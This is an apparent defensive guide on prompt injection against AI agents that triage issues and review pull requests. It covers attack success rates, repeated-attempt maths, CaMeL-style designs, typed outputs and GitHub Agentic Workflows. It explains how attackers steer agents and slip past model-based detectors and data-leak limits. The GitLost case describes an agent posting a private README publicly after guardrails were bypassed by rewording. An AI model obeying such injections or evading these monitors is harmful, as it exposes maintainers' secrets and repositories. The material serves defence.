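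Many of the successful attacks presented the harmful action as part of the user's task, for example as a step that company policy required first. Repeating the task doesn't help against this, because the harmful action appears to serve it. A classifier can't reliably catch these attacks without also blocking a lot of harmless text. Nasr and colleagues still consider classifiers useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks.

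They also argue that training can produce real resistance only if developers keep generating new attacks against the model during training. *SecPO* (2026) follows this approach. The best of three adaptive attacks succeeded 13.3% of the time against its model and 94.0% against Meta-SecAlign. That is a large improvement, but it comes from the developers' own tests, and Meta-SecAlign's first results looked even better. *RAISED* (2026) presents another new method and claims robustness only against fixed attacks. It also reports an adaptive attack, but that attack mostly failed to get started, and the paper rightly doesn't count the result as evidence of robustness.

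OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes training an attacker and its defenders together. The attacker earns a reward for finding a real failure, and the defenders earn one for resisting attacks and still finishing their task. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol now fails on 0.05% of the attacker's direct injections, which go straight into the prompt.

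When Anthropic tried attacks from a public competition on the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, a single attempt succeeded 3.1% of the time, about sixty times the earlier rate. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, and it tested indirect injections, which arrive in the material the agent reads. Even so, a model's record against the attacker it trained with doesn't reliably predict how it will do against others. More training data doesn't always help either: Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training on more attacks made agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection may contain the same attack many times over.

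### 272,000 attempts

The competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed provides broader evidence than tests with any single automated attacker. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Fifteen of the 41 scenarios involved coding agents, some of them reviewing pull requests, and attackers could place their attacks in locations such as code comments, configuration files and pull-request descriptions. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent did something harmful and gave no sign of it in its final answer.

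Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rate across the coding scenarios was 2.5%. For each model, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, so the participants weren't running out of ideas.

The attacks also carried over between models. The 44 selected attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. One template worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes. An attacker can therefore develop an attack against a model that is hard to attack, then use it on projects without knowing which models they run.

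These rates don't predict what would happen in a real project. The participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, which made their work easier. Most of the models also ran without extended reasoning, which may have made them weaker.

### Are newer models good enough?

The argument that input filters will soon be out of date, and that maintainers should just use the best model, is stronger than it was in 2025. In Anthropic's adaptive coding test, 7.03% of attack attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.56% against Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded across 129 browser scenarios.

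That zero depends on added safeguards, including classifiers that check what the agent reads and what it tries to do. Without them, attacks on the same model succeeded in 11 of the 129 scenarios. In the coding test, Anthropic's classifiers for incoming text cut the success rate from 0.56% to 0.18%, so filtering helped even a very resistant model. However, these classifiers inspect the results of tool calls, so they may not help a workflow that pastes an issue's text directly into the prompt.

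Published attack success rates also don't fall steadily from one release to the next. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding test, according to VentureBeat. The later Opus 4.8 did much worse in the coding test that Anthropic reported in July. The two tests may have used different attackers, which is a good reason not to rely on a rate measured against an older one.

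The newest results show how much the attacker matters. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) of Google DeepMind note in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that, by autumn 2026, recent Gemini models and some Claude models fell to fewer than 1% of the attacks collected in the competition. They then built a stronger attacker made of sixteen agents that work in teams, share notes and can look up each other's best attempts. Together the agents get up to 320 attempts at each of 100 scenarios.

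When weaker Gemini models attacked Gemini 4 Argon, it resisted in every scenario for the first 150 attempts. When Argon attacked itself, it resisted in 87% of scenarios after 150 attempts and in 66% by the end. Three leading open models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, resisted in only 1% to 5% of scenarios after 150 attempts, so a maintainer who picks one of them for cheap triage gets very little protection from the model itself.

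The attackers' goals in this test were harmless actions unrelated to the user's task, so a model couldn't refuse an action because it looked dangerous. Attempts to steal a credential might well succeed less often. But many actions in a repository look harmless too, such as adding a label or closing an issue, and a label can start further automation. The tests also left out the filters that Google normally runs around its models.

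### What a 0.5% failure rate means

A success rate of 0.5% sounds safe, and it would be if each attacker tried once. Suppose an attacker makes n independent attempts, each with probability p of success. All of them fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the probability of at least one success is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p = 0.005, an attacker who makes n = 200 attempts has a 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63 chance of succeeding at least once. That chance passes 50% at 139 attempts and 95% at 598.

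| Success per attempt | 10 attempts | 200 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.5% | 4.9% | 63% | 99.3% |
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 9.5% | 39% |

If a filter cuts the success rate to a tenth, an attacker has to try about ten times as often to get the same result. This helps against someone who sends one message to many projects and moves on, but much less against someone who is targeting a particular project and can automate the attempts.

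Real attempts aren't independent, however. In Anthropic's coding test, the attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. If each attempt had independently had a 0.56% chance of success, the attacker would have succeeded at least once in about 27 scenarios, but it did so in only 13. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports an older result with the same pattern. A single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, and at least one of 100 attempts succeeded 63% of the time, whereas the formula gives 99%.

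This is probably because success rates vary widely between scenarios, which an average doesn't show. If attacks never work in half of all projects and work 1% of the time in the rest, the average is still 0.5%, but at least one of 200 attempts succeeds in 87% of the weak projects and in none of the others, or 43% overall. The formula therefore overestimates the risk across all projects and underestimates it for the weak ones, and a maintainer doesn't know which kind they have.

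Attackers also learn from their failures, which has the opposite effect. Against Argon, they had succeeded in 13 scenarios after 150 attempts. At a constant success rate, they would have succeeded in about 26 after 320 attempts, but they succeeded in 34.

How much this matters depends on how easily an attacker can keep trying. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they are attacking and risk detection with repeated attempts. This is less true of a public repository, where the workflow file shows the prompt, the tools and often the model. An attacker can copy the workflow into a private repository and practise there, as Aikido and Khan did for their demonstrations. Each attempt then takes only a model call, and the maintainers see nothing until the attacker uses the finished attack on their repository. Limiting how many issues a new account can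 open won't prevent this.

Maintainers can run the same kind of test on their own agent, but a few runs without a successful attack don't establish much. Isbarov and colleagues ran each of their attacks five times, and they calculate that five failed attempts are compatible with a success rate of up to 43.4%. To show with 95% confidence that one attack succeeds less than 0.5% of the time, a maintainer would need about 600 runs with no successes. The maintainer would have to repeat those runs after changing the model or updating the action.

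## How can the agent's actions be limited before it reads anything?

A maintainer has less need to repeat 600 test runs after every update if a successful injection can't do much. Before the agent reads a stranger's text, the maintainer can set which tools it has, the order it uses them in and the format of its answer. Ordinary software enforces these limits, so they hold however an attacker words the injection.

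### Choosing the tools

An allowlist blocks every tool except those it names, while a denylist permits every tool except those it names. If an update to the agent's software adds a tool for fetching web pages, an older denylist permits it, but an allowlist blocks it until the maintainer adds it. A denylist also relies on the maintainer to think of every dangerous tool. Someone who blocked only the shell would have overlooked the file reader that Microsoft's researchers used to get the Anthropic key. With an allowlist, the agent sometimes lacks a tool it needs, and its reviews suffer until somebody notices.

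An allowlist that includes a general shell gives little protection, because a shell can do the work of almost every other tool. If the agent can run a download program from the command line, it can still reach the web after its web tool is switched off. It can also use shell commands to bypass rules about which files it may read or change. The only limits that still hold are those that the code host, the operating system and the network enforce from outside the agent, such as the job's permissions and its egress allowlist.

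Permitting only certain commands is better, but many ordinary programs can start other programs. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, give the example of `find`, which searches for files but can also run code on those it finds. They recommend a purpose-built tool that can only search. Permitting the project's own test command is an even easier mistake, because it looks like one fixed command but runs whatever code is on the contributor's branch.

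Having a person approve each command doesn't help much either. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that many commands mean little to non-experts, and that an attacker can choose ones that look innocent. In CI, usually nobody is watching to approve commands.

A review agent can work without a shell if it has tools to list the changed files, read part of a file in its old or new version, and search the code for a string. The software behind these tools should take the repository and the pull request's number from GitHub's event. The model then supplies only a path, a range of lines or a search string, so no tool call could carry out an injected instruction to open another repository. Restricting a tool to one repository in this way would have blocked Levi's GitLost attack on private repositories.

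Restricting the tools to one pull request also reduces the number of strangers whose text the agent reads. If the agent can browse every issue in the project, an attacker can leave an injection in any of them and wait for the agent to read it.

The tools should read files from Git's stored history and never from the runner's disk. That way, they can't open the system files where Microsoft found the key, and a symbolic link planted on the contributor's branch can't lead them to a file outside the repository.

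Restricting where an agent can write doesn't limit what it can read, so maintainers have to restrict reading separately. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), a working draft for the company's agent product, lets maintainers list the other repositories that an agent's proposed changes may target. If they list none, the agent can propose changes only to its own repository.

### Six patterns for an agent that reads untrusted text

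Tools that look harmless on their own can do damage when combined. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues therefore start from the stricter principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can meet this standard with current models. Their six patterns meet it to varying degrees by limiting what the agent can do.

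In the action-selector pattern, the model translates a request into one of several predefined actions and never receives the results. If the request comes from a maintainer, a stranger's text has no influence, because the model doesn't read any. This suits commands such as "run the labeller on this issue again", but it can't produce a review or a summary, which both require reading the pull request or issue. In a similar design, a labeller reads a stranger's issue and picks one of several fixed labels. The stranger can influence that choice, so every available label has to be safe for a stranger to pick.

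Plan-then-execute lets the agent see results but fixes the list of tool calls beforehand. Suppose a user asks an assistant to email today's schedule to their boss. An injection in a calendar entry can change the body of the email, but it can't add a second email or change the recipient. Loosely specified steps are still risky. If the plan is only to find and move files, an injection could make the agent find confidential ones and move them to a public drive. The pattern fits issue summaries well because every run needs the same steps, which the maintainer can write into the workflow once. It fits review less well because the next file a reviewer should open often depends on the code it has just read.

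With map-reduce, a separate model call handles each item, and a later step combines the results. That step can be ordinary code that tolerates a few bad results, or a model that receives only restricted values, such as a number or a yes/no answer. A malicious item can then corrupt only its own result. This is useful for sorting a backlog of issues. A review agent could also use one call per changed file, which would stop a comment in one file from influencing the findings on another, but it would miss any bug that is visible only when reading two files together.

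In the dual-model pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, a privileged model plans and uses the tools, while a quarantined model with no tools reads the untrusted text. The quarantined model's answer goes into a variable, which the privileged model can pass on by name without seeing the contents. A stranger who wrote the untrusted text can still control the answer, and the quarantined model can leak anything it was given to read. The pattern suits summaries. In a review, the quarantined model has to do all the analysis, so the pattern protects the repository but not the verdict. The four-job reviewer works in much the same way, with fixed scripts in place of the privileged model.

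Code-then-execute replaces the list of steps with a program that the model writes before it sees any untrusted text. The program can contain conditions and loops, and it can call quarantined models. Untrusted text can change the program's values and affect which branch runs, but it can't add new branches. This design is most useful when maintainers give an agent many different requests. A summariser does the same thing every time, so a person can write its program.

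The last pattern, context minimisation, removes text from the model's context once the model no longer needs it. For example, a car dealer's chatbot can turn a customer's question into a database query and then delete the question before it writes the reply, so an injected demand for a discount is gone when the model writes the offer. But anything derived from the deleted text can still carry an injection. In a medical example, the chatbot deletes the patient's message but keeps its own summary of the symptoms, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend replacing that summary with a form that has no free-text fields. An agent that answers issues from the project's manual could use this pattern by choosing a page, discarding the issue and writing from the page alone. An agent that reviews pull requests can't, because it needs the diff until it finishes the review.

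For coding agents, the safest design they consider shows the agent only a strictly formatted description of outside code, for instance with function names of at most 30 characters. That may be enough for an agent using a library, but it is no use to a reviewer, which has to judge the comments and code the design removes.

### CaMeL, step by step

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a gap in the dual-model pattern. Willison (2025) retells its example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and the meeting notes contain Bob's address. The quarantined model extracts the address from the notes, so an injection there can make it return the attacker's address. The assistant then follows the correct plan but sends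 the document to the attacker.

CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", is a form of code-then-execute that also tracks where each value came from. Suppose a maintainer asks a CaMeL agent to find out which component issue 812 concerns and ask that component's owner to look at the issue.

First, the privileged model receives the request and a description of the tools, and writes a plan in a restricted version of Python. Simplified, it might look like this:

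```python
issue = read_issue(812)
component = ask_quarantined_model(
    "Which component does this concern?", issue, Component)
owner = look_up_owner(component)
post_comment(812, mention=owner, text="Please take a look.")
```

Next, an interpreter, which is ordinary software, works through the plan and makes each tool call itself. It stores the issue's text in a variable and never passes that text to the privileged model.

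On the second line, the interpreter gives that text to the quarantined model, which has no tools and must return a value of the requested type, here one of the project's component names.

The interpreter attaches tags called capabilities to every value, which record the value's sources and who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their tags, so `component` and `owner` both count as derived from a stranger's text.

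Finally, before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short Python function that checks the tool, its arguments and their tags, then allows or denies the call. For Bob's document, the policy could block sending anything to an address taken from the notes, or require the user's approval first.

An injection in issue 812 can't add a step to this plan, but it can make the quarantined model choose the wrong component, so the wrong person is notified. If the plan had asked for a username as free text, the attacker could have named anyone, and only the policy could have stopped the notification.

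*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026) calls these two kinds of protection control-flow integrity and data-flow security. The first means only the planner determines which calls can run and under what conditions. The second means untrusted data can't manipulate the arguments of those calls or the values that decide which branch runs. Separating the two models achieves control-flow integrity, but data-flow security depends on the policies, which somebody has to write and maintain.

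### What CaMeL costs, and what came after it

Debenedetti and colleagues claimed that CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo, a standard test in which agents carry out tasks with simulated email, banking and travel tools while attackers plant injections in the data. Later reruns support the security claim but suggest that CaMeL can make the agent much less useful. In tests for *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival defence, none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded. But CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks without attacks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw, which keeps the usual loop of tool calls. SecureClaw's developers ran this comparison themselves and had to adapt CaMeL's code to their set-up, which may have caused it to fail some tasks.

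*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) compared CaMeL with and without its policy checks. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, turning the checks on halved the number of tasks CaMeL completed. Without the checks, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against one model, but every attack failed once they were on. A project that installs CaMeL but postpones writing the policies is therefore only partly protected.

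Two other attacks succeeded without the checks because of the plan. The task was to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, so the privileged model wrote a program with a branch for every tool, which ran whichever tool the file named. The attacker controlled the file and could therefore again choose any tool. A maintainer who asks an agent to "do what the issue says" risks the same result.

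Reviewing code is hard for any system that plans first. Foerster and colleagues faced a similar problem with agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen, since what to click depends on what appears. Their planner prepared in advance for many possible situations, with about 40 branches per plan on average, compared with fewer than four in AgentDojo plans. The agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models without the restriction. An attacker could still steer the agent into the wrong prepared branch, for example with an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice. In a repository, a plan that alerts the security team whenever an issue is urgent has the same weakness, because anyone who files an issue can claim it is urgent.

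CaMeL checks its policies as it reaches each tool call, so a bad plan may run for some time before it fails. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks the whole plan before any tool runs. It maps all the paths the plan could take, then uses a program called a model checker to search the map for violations of a rule. A project could require, for instance, that the plan always check the text before posting a comment. If a path breaks the rule, the planner receives that path as feedback and tries again. The map simplifies loops, so the checker sometimes rejects a safe plan.

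Protection can also fail when one agent passes work to another. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) describes a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL without additional policies. The first fetched job applications from a database, the second summarised them, and the third was supposed to send the summary to a colleague. An injection in the database passed harmlessly through the first two agents as data. But the third received the summary as part of its instructions, so it also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

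Multi-CaMeL, their remedy, uses separate channels for trusted instructions and untrusted data, so the third agent's planner never reads the summary. In their adapted version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The last two rates are close, but the constructed attack shows that CaMeL on each agent can still be bypassed. Multi-CaMeL made the agents less useful, though the loss was modest for the strongest models.

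Garby and colleagues address a different weakness: nobody has proved that CaMeL tracks data correctly. They found, for example, that a program can reveal a secret through a line it doesn't run. If a public variable keeps its old value because a condition on the secret was false, the variable now depends on the secret, but CaMeL doesn't tag it. They built an agent, RANDORI, on a small programming language whose security properties they proved with a proof assistant. It completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without its checks, and it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. Those two succeeded because a plan had explicitly marked untrusted data as acceptable.

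If an agent only reviews pull requests or only summarises issues, a maintainer can get much of the benefit with a simpler system by writing the plan by hand and restricting what the model may return.

### An issue summariser with typed output

Typed output consists of fields with declared types, such as a number or one item from a list. A hypothetical project has 12 components and 400 open issues. For each new issue, its summariser returns three closed fields, which allow only listed values, and one short text.

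| Field | Permitted values | Number of outcomes | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | Bug, feature request, question, documentation, other | 5 | 2.3 bits |
| Component | One of the project's components | 12 | 3.6 bits |
| Duplicate | One of 400 open issues, or none | 401 | 8.6 bits |
| Summary | Up to 600 characters of plain text | Practically unlimited | About 3,900 bits |

The closed fields allow 5 × 12 × 401 = 24,060 combinations. An attacker who has completely taken over the agent and encodes a secret in their published values can therefore leak at most log₂ 24,060 ≈ 14.6 bits per run, or about two letters.

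But the attacker can open more issues, and after n runs they may have 14.6 × n bits. A key of 40 random characters, each chosen from 64 possibilities, contains 240 bits, so 17 issues are enough to extract it. A private source file of 10,000 bytes contains up to 80,000 bits and would take about 5,500 issues. Closed fields therefore protect large amounts of data quite well but hardly protect a key.

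The real limit is slightly higher than 14.6 bits, because an attacker may also learn something from how long a run takes or whether a check rejects its answer. Garby and colleagues found such a leak in CaMeL. A secret can affect whether a policy blocks a plan, so the outcome can reveal one bit of it. CaMeL then retries, which lets an attacker extract the whole secret one bit at a time.

FIDES, a system similar to CaMeL, has an optional exception that lets yes-or-no answers and choices from short lists pass a policy because they can carry so little information. Its developers did not enable the exception in their tests. Garby and colleagues object that on any given run, nobody can tell whether such a value is a genuine answer or part of a leak.

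A daily quota slows the attacker, but 20 runs a day can still leak about 291 bits, which is more than the whole key. The quota also has to count across runs, but the limits in GitHub's draft specification apply to each run separately, and simultaneous runs don't coordinate.

The free text removes even this modest protection. With 95 printable characters, a 600-character summary can carry about 3,900 bits, roughly 270 times as much as the closed fields, so the 240-bit key fits into a single summary. An attacker can also encode the key in the choice of words, so that a credential scanner finds only an ordinary paragraph. No check on the text can reliably prevent this, so the agent that writes the summary must hold no secrets. The model key stays behind the proxy, and the agent reads only issues that are already public.

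To fill in the duplicate field, the agent has to compare the new issue with 400 others that strangers also wrote. If it reads them all at once, one old issue with an injection can influence every field for every new issue. A map-reduce design would compare the new issue with one old issue at a time and accept only a yes or no. An ordinary text search could save money by first selecting the ten most similar issues.

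This confines the malicious issue to its own comparisons, but an attacker can fill it with common terms so that the search selects it often. The summariser could then wrongly label one report after another as a duplicate of it, and a workflow that closes duplicates automatically would close reports of real bugs. The summariser should only suggest duplicates, and a script can warn the maintainers when many reports are suddenly matched to one issue.

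### Checking what comes out

Many model providers can force a model to produce output in a given format. This prevents accidental formatting errors, but it doesn't stop an attacker who controls the machine and can write any file on it. A separate job therefore has to repeat the check, as in the four-job reviewer. It rejects an answer with a missing or extra field, a type or component that isn't on the list, or a summary that is too long. The duplicate's issue number has to be in a list of open issues that a script fetched before the agent started.

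GitHub's draft requires two rounds of checks. The first runs when the agent proposes a change, so the agent can correct mistakes. The second runs in the job with write access, which checks the structure and number of the proposals, cleans the text, and checks links, target repositories and references to other items before it contacts GitHub. If a check fails, the job doesn't carry out the proposal.

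The summary's text needs its own rules. A link can lead a maintainer to a fake login page. An image can leak data without a click, because loading it sends its URL, including anything the attacker encoded there, to the server that hosts it. A mention notifies a person and may start another bot. GitHub's draft sets generous general-purpose limits of 10 mentions, 50 links and 65,536 characters per comment. It filters links by domain only if the maintainers list permitted domains, and it leaves code blocks untouched.

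A plain-text summary doesn't need links, images or mentions, so the script can strip them all. Removing text can join the pieces on either side into a new link, so the script should check the result and discard the summary if any links, images or mentions remain. Stripping also damages some legitimate summaries. For example, many JavaScript package names start with @, as mentions do. Showing the summary in a code block avoids this, since GitHub doesn't activate links or mentions there, but the script must first remove any characters that could end the block.

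The number of actions is simple to cap for this agent. Each run may set at most one type and one component, suggest one duplicate and post one comment, all on the issue named in the event. Cost caps should limit input length, model calls and running time for each run, as well as total spending per day. If a run can cost up to five cents, an attacker who opens 1,000 issues overnight can cause a $50 bill. A daily budget of $5 would stop the agent after 100 runs at that price. Later issues would then go without a summary, which is tolerable.

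### Valid but misleading

Suppose somebody reports that users can log in without a password, and the summariser returns "question", "documentation", no duplicate and the sentence "The user asks how to set up login." The script accepts this answer because every value is on its list and the text contains no links and is under 600 characters. It doesn't check whether the answer matches the issue. GitHub's draft describes the same remaining risk and recommends monitoring and regular review.

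A reporter has little reason to play down their own report. They are more likely to exaggerate it, which they could do in the issue without attacking the summariser. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues similarly argue that a malicious product review that can affect only its own score achieves little more than a well-written fake one. The danger is greater if the agent also summarises comments, because any commenter can then distort somebody else's report. It is also greater if maintainers trust the project's own bot more than they would trust a stranger and stop opening the original issue.

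The workflow could require the summariser to support each statement with an exact quotation from the issue, which a script can check against the text. This makes invented statements easier to catch, but it can't reveal omissions. A summary of the login report could accurately quote the sentence about the user's operating system and leave out the one about the password. The maintainer would find that sentence only by opening the issue, and should do so before anyone closes it or lowers its priority.

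## What do the tools on offer protect, and what do they leave to the maintainer?

A maintainer who builds the issue summariser by hand must write and maintain several jobs, a validation script and a proxy. GitHub's own agent product, GitHub Agentic Workflows, supplies most of these parts ready-made. It began as a research project at GitHub Next and became generally available on 28 October 2026, on the Free, Team and Enterprise plans, as Rojas (2026) reports in *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*. The agent can be Copilot, Claude, Codex or another supported model's agent.

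### From a Markdown file to a workflow

The maintainer writes a single Markdown file. Its header sets the trigger, permissions, tools and network access, and its body tells the agent in plain English what to do. A minimal issue summariser might look like this:

```yaml
---
on:
  issues:
    types: [opened]
permissions:
  contents: read
  issues: read
network: defaults
tools:
  github:
    toolsets: [default]
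safe-outputs:
  add-comment:
---
Summarise the new issue in two sentences for the maintainers.
```

The agent gets only read permissions. `safe-outputs` lists the staged writes it may propose, in this case a comment.

GitHub Actions can't run this file directly. A compiler turns it into an ordinary workflow, called the lock file, and the maintainer commits both. According to GitHub's *Security Architecture*, the compiler rejects invalid settings and permits only certain expressions (placeholders that GitHub replaces with values from the event). The compiler also replaces the version names of actions with full commit identifiers. In strict mode, which is on by default, it rejects write permissions for the agent and wildcards in the list of network domains. Three more scanners look for other mistakes, but only if the maintainer turns them on.

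The draft specification for safe outputs also covers tampering after compilation. The compiler computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of the header, and the workflow checks that hash before running. This catches someone who raises a limit in one file without recompiling. It doesn't stop an attacker who can commit both a new header and a matching lock file, for which GitHub recommends branch protection and code review.

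The body of the file gets less scrutiny. GitHub explains that the workflow loads it at run time, so an edit to the agent's instructions takes effect on the next run without recompiling. This makes the wording easy to adjust, but it also means reviewers have to read such edits as carefully as they would code.

### Who and what gets in

The first job in the compiled workflow checks who triggered the event and, by default, continues only if that person has write access or a higher role, according to GitHub's *Security Best Practices*. Workflows that start on a pull request also skip pull requests from forks. To do this, the compiler adds a condition that compares the source and target repositories' identifiers, which don't change when someone renames a repository.

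These defaults are safe largely because they keep strangers out. The contributor who fixed the date bug from her fork would get no AI review, and most people who report bugs would get no summary. A maintainer who wants to serve them has to explicitly allow forks and set `roles: all`, which GitHub describes as high risk in public repositories. Even then, a fork's run under `pull_request` normally has no model key. Public projects that most want an agent for outside contributions therefore have to give up the first protection, keeping strangers out, and rely on the later ones.

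If the caller passes, a second job cleans the text of the event. It makes these changes, among others:

- It puts mentions and phrases such as "fixes #123" in code formatting, so that they don't notify anyone or link issues.
- It replaces links with "(redacted)" unless they use HTTPS and lead to a permitted domain.
- It normalises Unicode characters and removes control characters.
- It cuts the text at 0.5 MB or 65,000 lines.
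- It turns the angle brackets of HTML tags into round ones.

The last rule also applies to HTML comments. In GitHub's example, it changes the brackets around a hidden comment but leaves the words, which a model can still read. This is weaker than deleting the comment, although it does make the hidden text visible if the agent copies it into a reply. Most of the other rules protect people and bots that later read the output. An instruction in ordinary sentences passes through all the rules unchanged. The cleaning also works only if the workflow's author puts the cleaned text in the prompt instead of the raw event fields, which GitHub warns against using.

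Integrity filtering screens content by who wrote it. The agent reads issues and pull requests through tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to other software. A gateway checks each result and removes items below a chosen trust level before they reach the model. The four levels, from strictest to loosest, are `merged`, `approved`, `unapproved` and `none`. Public repositories automatically use the `approved` level, which admits content from owners, members and collaborators.

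This filter doesn't examine the wording of an injection, so an attacker can't get past it by rephrasing. It suits an agent that writes a weekly report from the maintainers' own discussions. A triage agent can't use it in this form, because it has to read what strangers write. Trusted reviewers can let in individual items by adding an approval label, but a person then has to look at each issue before the agent does. The project must also prevent its labelling agent from applying that label. The gateway checks the results of tool calls, so it apparently doesn't cover issue text that the workflow has already placed in the prompt.

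The specification extends the trust levels to the agent's memory, the notes one run saves for the next. Each level has its own Git branch, and only runs at that level write to it. A run that reads strangers' issues therefore can't write to the memory of a run that handles only merged code. Cline had no such separation between its triage and release jobs, which shared a cache.

### Inside the sandbox

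The agent runs in a container, a walled-off part of the runner with its own files and network connection. Three other containers on the same machine hold the firewall, the model proxy and the MCP gateway. GitHub assumes that an attacker may fully control the agent's container, and relies on the operating system's kernel and the container software to keep the attacker out of the other three.

Container isolation is weaker than the isolation between two jobs, because containers share a kernel and a flaw in it could let an attacker escape. Projects that run their own compatible machines can try micro-VMs, which are small virtual machines with separate kernels. GitHub offers these as a preview.

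An empty container would be safest, but coding agents need compilers, interpreters and the project's build tools. GitHub therefore makes the runner's files visible inside the container, mostly read-only, and covers selected paths with empty directories. In *Under the hood*, GitHub acknowledges this as a trade-off between security and usefulness. A credential file is protected only if its path is covered, which is worth checking if an earlier step logs in to a cloud service.

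The firewall limits the agent's outgoing web traffic to an allowlist. Maintainers can add single domains or ready-made bundles, such as one for Python's package registry. A bundle saves work, but it opens destinations that an agent doesn't need if it only reads issues. GitHub's threat model excludes attacks that encode data in timing or similar side effects.

The model key stays in its own proxy. GitHub warns that this proxy doesn't authenticate callers in the agent's container, so any program an attacker starts there can spend money through it.

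GitHub's default spending caps limit the cost of an attack to at most about $50 a day per workflow, but they also let an attacker keep the agent out of service at will. GitHub counts model use in AI Credits worth $0.01 each, and by default stops a run at 1,000 credits ($10) and a workflow at 5,000 credits ($50) in 24 hours. In GitHub's sample figures for an issue-triage workflow, ordinary runs use about 25 to 39 credits, so the daily budget covers roughly 160 of them. Five hijacked runs that each reach the run cap would use up the same budget, and the workflow would then skip its agent until credits became available again.

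Organisations that use Copilot can avoid storing a model key. With the permission `copilot-requests: write`, a job can also use its repository token for model requests. GitHub recommends this over a personal access token. A stolen token would expire when the job ends.

### From a proposal to a comment

When the summariser finishes reading, it calls a tool to propose its comment. The tool checks the proposal's structure and adds the proposal to a file without contacting GitHub's servers. After the agent stops, a step searches the job's output files for the exact values of the workflow's secrets and masks them. This catches a key that the agent copied by accident, but not one that an attacker got the agent to write in another form.

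The job then uploads the file, and the rest of the workflow runs elsewhere. The specification forbids passing proposals through shared directories, environment variables or network connections, because stored uploads leave a record and have access controls.

Next, according to GitHub's *Threat Detection*, a separate job gives a second AI agent the workflow's instructions, the proposed outputs and any code patch to check. The agent answers yes or no on whether the material shows signs of prompt injection, whether it leaks a secret, and whether the patch contains something malicious. In the version documented in April 2026, a single yes or a crash of the detection job blocked every write. By November, GitHub let maintainers choose between blocking and review when the check finds something.

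The second agent has no write permission, so an attacker who hijacks it gains little except a false "no", but that is all the attacker needs at this point. Like any second model, it has to read text that the attacker may have dictated. It also uses the same engine as the first agent by default, and competition data from Dziemian and colleagues showed that injections that work on one model often work on others.

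If an injection hijacks the first agent with probability p, and the detector misses a successful hijack with probability q, the attack gets through with probability p × q. With p = 2% and q = 10%, that is 0.2%. But q is the miss rate for attacks that have already deceived a similar model, which may be much higher than the rate for attacks in general. An attacker can raise q further by practising against a private copy of both agents. If q reaches 90%, the attack gets through 1.8% of the time, compared with 2% without the detector.

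Maintainers can choose a different engine for the detector, add ordinary scanners for secrets or bad code, or use only the scanners. They can also turn detection off entirely, which GitHub suggests doing temporarily when investigating constant false alarms. A busy maintainer might forget to turn it back on.

Finally, a job with write permission runs the second round of checks that GitHub's draft requires. It performs only the kinds of action declared in the header, up to the declared number. Its permissions match those actions, so a job that posts issue comments can't push code. A maintainer can require a person's approval before this job starts, or set `staged: true` to preview the agent's actions without changing the repository.

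| Stage | What it limits | What decides |
|---|---|---|
| Compilation | Settings, expressions, versions of actions | Code |
| Caller and fork checks | Who can start the agent | Code |
| Input cleaning | Mentions, links, tags, length | Code |
| Integrity filter | Whose text the agent's tools return | Code, using roles and people's approvals |
| Container, firewall, key proxy | Files, destinations, access to the key | Code |
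| The agent's work | Whether it follows the maintainer or an injection | Model |
| Threat detection | Which proposals continue | Model, plus any scanners the maintainer adds |
| Write job | Kind, number and form of changes | Code |

Code makes most of the decisions in the table, but it can't judge what the comment says. Unless a person approves the summary, the workflow relies on the two model stages to ensure that it is true and that its contents may be made public.

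### GitLost: a leak through an allowed comment

GitLost, a demonstration that Levi of Noma Labs published in July 2026, exploited this gap. The workflow started when somebody assigned an issue. The agent read the issue's title and body. It could also read other repositories in the organisation, including private ones, and post a comment.

Levi opened an issue in a public repository that looked like a request from a sales executive after a customer meeting. An automation assigned the issue, which started the agent. As requested, the agent fetched the README files of a public and a private repository, and it posted both in a public comment. GitHub's guardrails resisted some versions of the request, but Levi got past them by rewording it. He needed no special access to the organisation and no code.

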